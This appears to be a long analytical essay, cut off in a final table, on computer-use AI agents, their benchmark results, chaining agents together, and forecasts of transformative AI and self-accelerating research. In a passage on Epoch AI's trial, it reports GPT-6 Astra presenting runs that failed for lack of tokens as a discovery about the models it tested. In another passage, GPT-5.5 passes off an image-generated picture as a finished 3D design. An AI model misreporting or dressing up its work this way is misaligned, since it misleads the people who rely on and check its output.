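Accountants, travel agents and claims handlers use different programs, but they all look at a screen, move a pointer and type. Programs can also connect directly through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets one program request data or actions from another, but someone has to build and maintain each connection. An agent that uses the screen as a person does needs no such connections. If such an agent can use any program, and desk jobs consist of using programs, then this single skill gives it access to all desk work.

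The start-up Adept made a strong version of this argument in 2022, when it introduced ACT-1, a model trained to take actions in software. Adept defined general intelligence as the ability to do anything a person can do in front of a computer, and said a practical path to it was a model that could use every existing program and website. When OpenAI later wrote of a universal interface, it claimed only that an agent could handle the many computer tasks for which nobody had built a special connection.

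The smaller claim is well supported. Batra (2026) points out in *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs* that flight search is a poor example, because travel companies already offer APIs and an agent has no reason to click through Google Flights. But a restaurant may publish its menu only as blurry photographs. Some of the 15,000 or more school districts in the United States list what they are buying in scanned documents, and one releases this information only on formal request. Such restaurants and districts are unlikely to build APIs for agents soon.

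Reading a page's code is not always enough either. In one of Batra's examples, an online shop greys out sold-out sizes, but the menu's code contains only the names of the sizes, and a separate script determines which are greyed out. An agent that looks at the finished page can immediately see which sizes are sold out.

Batra's browser agent, Navigator, reads the screen but can also write a few lines of code to fill in a whole form at once. Human reviewers found eight failures across the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web. So the screen seems to give agents access to nearly everything, even if clicking is often not the best way to act.

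Access to software is a small part of most jobs. A new employee can open the company's email, calendar and accounts software on her first morning, but may need months before she can do the job without help.

### Why clicking proved hard

In 1966, when programs could already prove theorems, MIT researchers asked some students to spend the summer writing a program to describe the objects in a picture. Computers didn't become good at this until the 2010s. Moravec's paradox is the name later given to this pattern, that things people find hard can be easy for a computer, while seeing and moving, which a one-year-old can do, are very difficult.

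*Computer Use* (2025), by the Ohio State University computer scientist Yu Su, argues that office software has produced a modern version of the paradox. Models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but agents completed only about 30% to 60% of the tasks on computer-use benchmarks, even though most of those tasks were simple. Su estimated that many users would need an agent to succeed at least 95% of the time before they could leave it to work alone.

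Su's explanation is that the screen shows only part of a program with its own rules, and the agent has to infer the rest. Unlike the rules of mathematics, these rules vary from one program to another, as do the terms. A piece of work is an "issue" on GitHub, a "ticket" in Jira and a "card" in Trello. One online shop requires a login before payment, while another creates the account after payment.

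Agents also lack information that nobody thinks to write down. A person ordering groceries chooses some products by brand and others by price, but may not be able to say which until she sees the choices. Workers know which approvals a purchase needs in their company. Amazon's cloud service has hundreds of tools that can be combined in thousands of ways, and professionals often train for months to get certified in it. Su doubted that an agent could learn this kind of thing without a long time on the job.

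Su concluded that reliable agents would have to be modular systems with parts that adapt, because no single model could contain the changing details of every website and company. Su also warned that agents might only "kind of work" for years.

That warning was too pessimistic about short tasks. Su based the 30% to 60% range partly on Online-Mind2Web, and both Navigator and the single-loop agent that Lu and colleagues built have since scored far above it without a large collection of specialised modules. Su's point about unwritten knowledge has held up better, partly because short benchmark tasks hardly test it.

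The 95% figure also depends on what the agent is used for. Su expected much of the early value to come from things people never get around to, such as claiming small refunds or appealing an insurer's decision. If an agent wins half the appeals its user would never have filed, the user is better off, as long as the failed ones do no harm.

### How OSWorld measures computer use

OSWorld, released in 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Each starts on a virtual machine with certain files, windows or accounts already set up. The agent receives a written instruction and works until it stops or runs out of steps. A script written for that task then inspects the machine, for example by opening a saved file or reading a setting, so the agent can use any method that leaves the right result. The score is the percentage of tasks the agent passes.

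In one task, the user has downloaded the slides for the first week of a programming course and wants the slides for the other weeks in the same folder, with their names unchanged. The task takes a fair amount of clicking, but the instruction leaves little doubt about the goal, and a script can easily check the folder.

The best model in the original study completed about 12% of the tasks. By the end of 2024 the record was 22.0%, and in January 2025 OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator. People had scored 72.4%, and the strongest models passed that figure in 2026.

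This was a real and quick achievement, but the 72.4% human score came from students who were new to the programs, so it doesn't show how well experienced workers do their own jobs. An assistant who got more than a quarter of such requests wrong would not keep the job for long in most offices, and 72.4% is well below the 95% that Su thought many users need.

Results also change when users choose the tasks. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people described something they wanted done on a computer. Two unnamed agents attempted it on identical machines, and the user judged which did better and whether each had done it correctly. The two best agents, both Claude models from 2025, got about 52% right.

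Some agents that had done well on OSWorld fell in the ranking. Agents that could combine clicking with code and other tools often chose the wrong tool for a user's request. CoAct-1, which assigns clicking and coding to separate agents, got 42% right. Teams of specialists may be prone to this problem, since the system has to choose the right one each time, but CoAct-1 received only 110 votes and ran on different models from the leaders. Newer agents would score much higher, but the changes in ranking suggest that the best agent on a fixed test may not be the best in an office.

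Companies have moved on to OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks and gives credit for completing parts of them. On a subset of tasks that work without the internet, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of speed, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 72.9%, but Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading, so the 0.3-point difference doesn't show which model is better. These scores are close to the old human figure only by coincidence, because they come from a harder test and include credit for unfinished tasks.

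Finding the right place to click is no longer the main difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on the screen of a professional program, but its results on professional assignments are much lower.

### Assignments from 55 fields

*Agents' Last Exam* attempts to test agents on work that professionals do. More than 300 experts in 55 fields have contributed or checked its tasks, all of which are non-physical. A page by Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, lists 147 public tasks from a collection of more than 1,500. Agents may use the screen, the command line or both, and only the result counts, according to Snorkel AI. One of the benchmark's developers said in a talk published by Snorkel AI that it should have been called the "first exam", because it is only an early attempt to test real workflows.

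Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel's list, passing 38.2% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra passes 34.2%, and GPT-5.5, the leader earlier in the year, passed about 26%. With credit for completed parts of tasks, Opus 5.5 scores 63.2%. If a pass means full marks, it averaged only about 40% on the tasks it failed, so many of them were far from finished.

OpenAI published newer results in November. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in partial credit and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, at about a twentieth of Fable's estimated cost per task. That would put the new Astra at around 64% or 65%, and Fable at around 59%. The comparison isn't quite even, because Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, leaving out nine that had used a fallback model.

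Another test, AutomationBench, covers business workflows, and scores have risen very quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%, and Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 31.4%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A low score is therefore likely to understate what agents will be able to do a few months later.

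An employer also needs to know whether an agent will succeed reliably. In one test, models use real spreadsheets and reports to answer questions such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

Researchers disagree about which fields such tests should cover. *Agents' Last Exam* follows a US government classification of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake because AI's effects are spread unevenly across the economy and many tasks aren't worth the price of a frontier model. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

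Kan and colleagues' choice of 11 fields makes sense for finding out where the best models will earn the most money. The broader selection is better for judging general capability, because the definition covers a clerk in a town planning office as much as a chip designer. An agent that excelled in all 11 fields could still be useless to the clerk.

### Work that somebody has to accept

A benchmark can give 65% credit for a report that is 65% right, but an employer has to decide whether to use the report. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, applied this stricter standard in a trial of six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees.

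In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. Even after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 made a crowded chart that was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

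GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a small experiment on other models. It gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report could have believed this claim.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, the trial will continue to show complete failure even as it covers less and less of the staff's work. Epoch is also only one research organisation, and many offices would probably accept less polished charts.

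In November 2026, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

The *Remote Labor Index* tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest share of projects judged acceptable has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.2 would probably do better.

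In one bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the finished room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. The center has tried an AI judge that opens the files in real applications, as a client would, but still considers human judges necessary.

| Test | Model | Credit for parts | Finished to the required standard |
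|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.2% | 38.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 34.2% |
| Epoch AI's own work | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 65% | None |
| Remote Labor Index | Fable 5 | Not reported | 15.8% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the tasks and graders differ. But the partial scores are all around 60% to 65%, while the share of finished work ranges from none to more than a third, so partial credit is a poor guide to how much of a job an employer could hand over to AI agents.

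Chaining could fix some of these failures more easily than others. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article breaks down the failures on the freelance projects from when the best agent managed only 2.5%. Incomplete or malformed files accounted for 35.7%, and work below a professional standard for 45.6%. A second agent could check every file and send the job back if any were missing or damaged. It could probably also have noticed that a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's experimental runs had returned nothing.

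A crowded chart is harder to fix this way, because a second copy of Fable 5.1, with the same examples of good design, might well approve the first copy's chart.

The length of a project seems to be less of an obstacle than the lack of a clear test. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to write a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop and has working windows, storage and a login screen. That is far more work than making a chart, but the agents could write and run tests for the code. Nobody has written a test for whether a reader will understand a chart at a glance.

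### What a job adds to its tasks

Before Epoch AI's larger trial, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate some of his own work, including building an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The AI failed every task. Ho estimated in *How close is AI to taking my job?* when AI would do each task well enough that he would want to use the results, but he said these forecasts didn't mean he expected to lose his job by early 2029. An agent could pass every test in a sample of Ho's work while Ho still chose the projects and decided what to do with the results.

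OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of work. They use agents heavily, but the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The researchers thought they were better than the models at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. But some who work on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent, and one doubted that the human advantage would last long. People may also overrate the part of their work they haven't yet handed over to agents.

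Instructions in an office are often unclear, and a good employee knows when to ask, because an employer gives no credit for a perfect answer to the wrong question. In the trials with users' own tasks, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that agents asked too few clarifying questions, and that users preferred agents that asked sensible ones. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps itself and asks when the answer could change the result, while continuing with the parts that don't depend on it. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, may be worse at this. The AI commentator Zvi complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, though he based this on users' impressions, not a controlled test.

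None of these tests measures learning over weeks. Each task starts afresh, so the scores don't show whether an agent would improve with experience or keep repeating its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes during a long programming project and search its earlier work, which should help within that project. An employer could test whether this amounts to learning a job by giving an agent the same job for three months, correcting its mistakes as a manager would, and comparing its errors in the first and last weeks. A chain of agents could take the same test, with only notes passed from one day's agents to the next.

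Responsibility is partly a skill. An employee with access to the company's email and bank account has to avoid doing damage while trying to help. The first version of Operator asked for confirmation before it sent an email or placed an order, and it declined all banking transactions. Models have since become much safer. On computer tasks that OpenAI had selected to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% on a measure of harmful outcomes and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%.

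Somebody has to take responsibility for an agent's work, however skilled the agent is. On one legal benchmark, a piece of work earns no credit towards the main pass rate if it contains a serious factual error, such as an invented court case. A law firm has good reason to be as strict, because the lawyer who submits a document is responsible for it. As long as she has to check every citation, the agent has taken over only the drafting part of her job. She could stop checking only if errors became very rare or if somebody else, such as an insurer, agreed to pay for them.

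Many jobs are also done largely away from a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and work, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard, but says the definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. A nurse updates records on a computer but also turns patients over in bed. A building manager can order a new boiler online, but someone has to inspect the old one in person.

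Fable 5.2 has also improved at controlling robots, though Anthropic says it never explicitly trained the model for some of the tasks. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. General ability may therefore carry over to physical work more easily than Moravec's paradox would suggest. But the test was only a simulation, and restarting the task can't undo a real robot's mistake, such as dropping a patient.

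## What chaining does to forecasts of transformative AI

Chaining could change forecasts of transformative AI if groups of agents succeed where single models would fail, or if they speed up the research that produces better single models.

### An extra route

Take a forecaster who gives single models a 40% chance of bringing about transformative AI by some date, and chained agents a 20% chance. (These numbers are invented.) If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one route works is

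1 − (0.60 × 0.80) = 0.52

and the second route raises the forecast by 12 percentage points. But chains consist of the same models, so the routes are probably not independent. If chaining works only 5% of the time in the cases where single models fail, the total is

0.40 + (0.60 × 0.05) = 0.43

and chaining adds only 3 points. The forecaster can still give chaining a 20% chance overall. Most of that 20% then falls in cases where single models succeed too, where it changes nothing. Two people can therefore agree on how likely chaining is to work and still disagree about what it adds, because they disagree about how often it would work after single models had failed.

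Much of what could stop single models would also stop chains. A shortage of chips would slow both, as would an inability to learn on the job if written notes turn out to be a poor substitute for such learning. And if coordination is a skill that models learn in training, good teams will tend to appear when good models do. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick says he had expected that people would need time to work out carefully how to organise agents, much as they build a company, but models learned to do it themselves.

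A stall in single models could instead make chaining more likely to work. If single models stalled near their present level, companies would have enormous data centres and a strong reason to connect their existing models well. Chaining might then work in 30% of the cases where single models fail, which would bring the total to 58%.

The 5% figure seems to fit the evidence so far better. Nearly all the successful teams have been copies of one general model, and if single models fail, the most likely reason is a gap in ability that every copy shares.

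However, chaining may also raise the 40%, which the calculation holds fixed. If teams of agents speed up AI research enough to lift the chance for single models from 40% to 45%, and chaining still works in 5% of the remaining cases, the total is about 48%. Most of the increase over 40% then comes from faster research.

### How fast ten thousand agents work

Economists have long studied how much sooner a job gets done when more people work on it. They use a number called λ (lambda), the "stepping on toes" parameter. If N workers share a task, they work

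N^λ

times as fast as one. At λ = 1, ten workers are ten times as fast. At λ = 0, extra workers don't help at all.

Toby Ord estimated λ for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents at between 0.5 and 0.7, which Understanding AI reports is in line with economists' estimates for people. In one of the comparisons behind this estimate, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to do equally well. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they worked at the same time, they could finish in about half the time, which gives λ = 0.5.

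The total number of tokens grows as N^(1−λ), so the same parameter gives the price of the extra speed.

| Agents | Speed, compared with one agent | Total tokens, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 to 2.6 times | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 10,000 | 100 to 630 times | 16 to 100 times |

At these rates, one copy of OpenAI's model would have needed between one and six years to get as far on the Navier–Stokes problem as 10,000 copies did in 88 hours. OpenAI would presumably have trained several better models by then.

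The bottom row is an extrapolation. OpenAI has published results for teams of up to about 16 agents, and Noam Brown has said that good experiments with thousands would cost too much. The little evidence from larger teams suggests that the gains may flatten sooner. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Understanding AI, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 or 30 caught up with more time.

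λ also depends on the task. 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese account of Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Brown, reports Brown's rough ranking. Searching the web for a long report divides very well among agents and mathematics fairly well, but writing a novel hardly divides at all. Computer use probably covers most of that range, from flight searches to expense forms.

It wasn't obvious beforehand that a model could make good use of so much extra computing power. In an essay published by Forethought (2026), a research group that studies rapid AI progress, James Tillman uses the term "compute extrapolation" for a model's ability to keep improving when it thinks for longer than it did in training. Suppose a company trains a model on problems that each take up to 100,000 tokens of thinking. Early reasoning models probably stopped improving at about the amount they had practised with, but some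 newer ones keep improving with a million tokens or a billion. A company with such a model can train it on inexpensive problems and spend heavily only where the answer is worth it. Otherwise, to spend a very large sum on one important problem, the company would first have to spend as much on each of many practice problems.

Tillman expects this to bring the most impressive capabilities sooner, and adding agents is one way to achieve them. A forecaster could easily misread the result. When a team spends millions of dollars on one theorem, it shows what AI can do at that price, but transformative AI depends on what AI can do at prices that millions of users will pay. A capability can be demonstrated years before it is available at those prices.

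### What faster thinking does for research

AI research consists partly of thinking and writing code, and partly of waiting for experiments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experiments take a share e = 30% of the time and agents make everything else s times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

With 10,000 agents, research goes about 3.3 times as fast whether s is 100, the low estimate, or 630, because waiting for experiments takes up nearly all the time in both cases. Ten agents would already make research 1.9 to 2.3 times as fast.

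The share of research time that experiments take therefore matters much more than the number of agents. If experiments took 10% of the time, speeding up the thinking a hundredfold would make research about nine times as fast. If they took 50%, it would make research only about twice as fast.

Brown gave much the same reason for doubting that automated research would make progress 100 times faster overnight. Mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, but machine learning needs experiments, and many have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Brown called a threefold speed-up enormous, given how fast AI already improves, and would not rule out a speed-up of 50% or one of tenfold.

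The share is not fixed, though. Agents might design smaller experiments, run more of them in parallel, or work out in advance which ones are pointless. Patel asked Brown how much progress OpenAI would lose if it had a hundredth of its computing power and all the world's cleverest people. Brown said it would lose a good deal but would not become a hundred times slower, which suggests that good judgement can replace some experiments.

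So far the agents have not replaced many researchers. Naam points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. The agents may have made each experiment more useful, which a count wouldn't show. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it reported that its internal use of agents had grown about 22-fold in six months, but cautioned that this did not measure research progress (quoted by thezvi in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*).

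In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One Gemini 4 model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

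At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI helping to improve AI was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The interview gave no size for the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升* (2026). Something may have changed between the October account and this one, but October's is better evidence for now because it included measurements, while November's came from an executive describing a successful product line. Neither account isolates the effect of chaining, since a researcher using a single coding assistant also counts as AI helping to build AI.

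An older Google result shows how a gain in one part of a system can produce a much smaller gain in the whole. AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut training time by about 1%, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. That piece of code must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

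### Whether research could feed on itself

A threefold speed-up would bring the forecast date of transformative AI closer without producing an explosion. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement would have to make the next one come sooner.

As a simplified example, suppose an advance in software halves the computing power each agent needs, so that the same computers can run twice as many. Twice as many agents do research 2^λ times as fast, or 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast using Ord's estimates. The next halving will then arrive sooner only if it takes less than 1.4 to 1.6 times as much work as the last. If it takes more because good ideas have become harder to find, progress slows down.

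People who model an intelligence explosion have often assumed larger gains. Naam compares two such models. In one, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. In the other, by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of nearly 1.4. Extra researchers would then make each other more productive, the opposite of what Ord's data show.

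Naam thinks extra agents add little besides speed, and estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Ord found the estimate of λ less reassuring, because he had hoped for a lower figure, which would have made an explosion less likely.

Ord and Naam are partly measuring different things, so both can be right. Ord compares a larger team with one agent that thinks more, and finds that ten times as many agents are worth three to five times as much thinking. Naam looks at how much test scores rise, and scores often go up by a fixed amount each time thinking is multiplied by the same factor. Research output may follow neither pattern, because a new training method can be worth far more than a few points on a test. Understanding AI suggests that λ may be higher for AI research than for other work, because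 research takes a long time and researchers can often check their progress, and teams have done best on tasks like that.

Brown also said that a group of agents working on AI research would only have to make a better learner, which could be more general, and would not have to be good at everything itself. A chain that can't do ordinary office tasks, such as filing an expense form, might therefore still bring general capability closer, though that capability would be in a single model rather than in the chain.

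### When a firm lets agents run unchecked

To be transformative, AI agents have to change how ordinary firms work, as well as research laboratories. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how a firm would decide where to use them. It defines a "chain" as a series of consecutive steps that AI completes without a person checking the work between them, whether one agent does the steps or several.

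A worker can do a step by hand, or can ask AI to do it and check the result. If checking one attempt takes time t and the attempt succeeds with probability q, the worker expects to spend t/q, because failures mean trying again. In a chain, the worker checks only the final output, so the expected time is

t(last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
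|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is judged separately, the worker does the first two and AI does only the third, for a total expected time of 35.4. But if AI does all three and the worker checks only the end, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6. The chain fails about three times out of four but still takes less than half as long. AI does the second step, even though it is bad at it, because stopping for a person would add more time than the failures do.

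This depends on the generous assumptions that the final check catches every error, however early it occurred, and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. It also assumes that failed attempts do no damage and that AI attempts cost nothing. In practice, a worker who reads a finished report may well not notice that an agent fetched the wrong data two steps earlier. Firms that chain steps and check only the final result would save a lot of time but also let through some errors that a person would previously have caught.

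The order of the steps also affects how much AI a firm uses. In a second example, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. Each of the good steps takes 8 units by hand or 6 to check, and AI succeeds at it 70% of the time. If good and bad steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the total falls to about 24. Two jobs with exactly the same steps can therefore differ greatly in how well they suit AI. Forecasts that only add up the share of tasks AI can do leave out this effect of order.

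AI can also improve for a while without saving any time, and then quickly start to save a lot. In that example, doing two neighbouring steps by hand is faster as long as AI succeeds at each less than about 61% of the time, so an improvement from 30% to 60% saves no time. A further improvement to 90% cuts the time for the pair from 16 to 7.4. Someone who tracked only the hours saved would see AI suddenly become useful, even though its reliability had been rising steadily.

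Demirer and colleagues checked the model against data on which tasks people give to AI. Steps done by AI are next to each other more often than they would be by chance, and among similar steps, those with neighbours done by AI are more likely to be done by AI too. AI does less of the work in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered. These patterns fit the model but don't prove that saving checks is the cause, because neighbouring tasks also resemble each other in ways the data may not record. For many jobs, the researchers also had to ask a language model what order the tasks come in.

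### The slowest link

A product that needs code, testing and a customer's approval can't ship faster than the slowest of the three allows. Economists call this a Leontief technology. In the strictest version, tripling the amount of code doesn't get the product out any sooner if testing was already the limit.

Software firms now show something close to this. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been just over a third of the work. Another possible explanation is that much of the extra code was not worth releasing. Either way, a forecaster who measured progress by coding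 activity would have overestimated it several-fold.

More agents would help with the rest of the work only if they could do it. They could plausibly do testing, but they are less likely to be able to decide what customers want. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work of this second kind. It splits a task into many small decisions, a fraction ν of which are new to the agent and need a person. If ν is 5%, a project with 1,000 decisions needs a person 50 times, and a project ten times as large needs one 500 times. In this model, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the project unless ν is exactly zero.

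Taken literally, this would make progress look slow until nearly the end. As in Gwern's argument about waiting for human approval, the share of the work left to people limits the total speed-up, so automating the last few percent matters more than automating everything before it. Real work is less strict because people drop steps, accept lower quality, or buy a different product that doesn't need the missing step.

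Some of the limits on how fast AI can grow are physical. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026) that parts were in short supply: "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Teams of agents are especially vulnerable to such shortages because, by Ord's estimate, 10,000 agents use at least 16 times as much computing as one agent would for the same result.

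### How forecasts about agents have turned out

Forecasters began to estimate how much harnesses improve models in 2023, when AutoGPT had just failed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that improve an already trained model, including tools, better prompts and "scaffolding" that has a model plan and check its own work. It estimated that, for most techniques, getting the same improvement through training would have taken more than five times as much computing power, and for some more than twenty times.

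If training compute quadruples every year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 26. This roughly matched what followed. Harnesses brought abilities forward by a year or two, and better models then had many of those abilities without a harness. But combining techniques doesn't simply multiply their gains, and a technique that helps on one test may do nothing on another.

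*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, made more specific predictions about computer use. It predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by about August 2025 and 80% by December, the latter with a model that would be released to the public the following April. The first prediction came true a few weeks late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% at the end of September, and a harness built around GPT-5 reached 69.9% in early October. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026). The predictions were very accurate for a forecast of this kind, though the comparison is slightly loose because these scores come from a corrected version of the test.

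The scenario also predicted that agents would speed up research, and that part of the forecast looks too fast. In the scenario, AI assistants help the fictional leading company make algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. Google DeepMind, a real company with comparable models, was still reporting no significant speed-up in October. Agents achieved good scores on desktop tasks on schedule, but without the predicted speed-up in research, at least at Google.

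Large numbers of agents are central to the scenario in *AI 2027*. In March 2027, the scenario's company runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any person, but bottlenecks limit the speed-up in overall progress to about fourfold. This is close to the threefold speed-up that Brown thinks would be enormous.

Epoch AI's 2025 prediction about models trained to work together came true within about a year. Brown underestimated how quickly models would improve at mathematics. Brown estimated that the time a mathematician would need for the hardest problems models could solve had been growing tenfold each year, from about ten minutes for one competition to about 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On that trend, models would solve one of the Millennium problems in about 2028.

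It was solved two years early, and having many agents work together might account for some of the gap. If thinking 100 times as long let a model solve problems 100 times as long, then using 10,000 agents would be equivalent to at least two years of progress on the trend. But longer thinking probably helps less than that, and Brown mostly credits the model.

Forecasts of AI progress have usually been too slow. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, missed by the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies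 reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and models scored 94% by September.

This record is a reason to distrust confident claims that agents can't do something, but it isn't evidence for chaining in particular, because revenue figures don't distinguish work done by one agent from work done by fifty.

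### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens this century. The panel answered in April and May, before the summer's results from teams of agents. The milestone is also hard to reach, because it would be delayed if AI fell short in a single occupation, and the groups surveyed have previously underestimated AI progress.

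Two people with very different views moved in the same direction during the year. Ord's *Broad Timelines* records that Patel's earlier median for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role was 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

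In 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, told Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away* that he expected to wait until 2045 or later and found an intelligence explosion implausible. In a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil put the chance of an explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median for full automation had moved earlier, to 2040.

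Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. He thinks that soon afterwards there could be billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything.

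| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Role of many agents |
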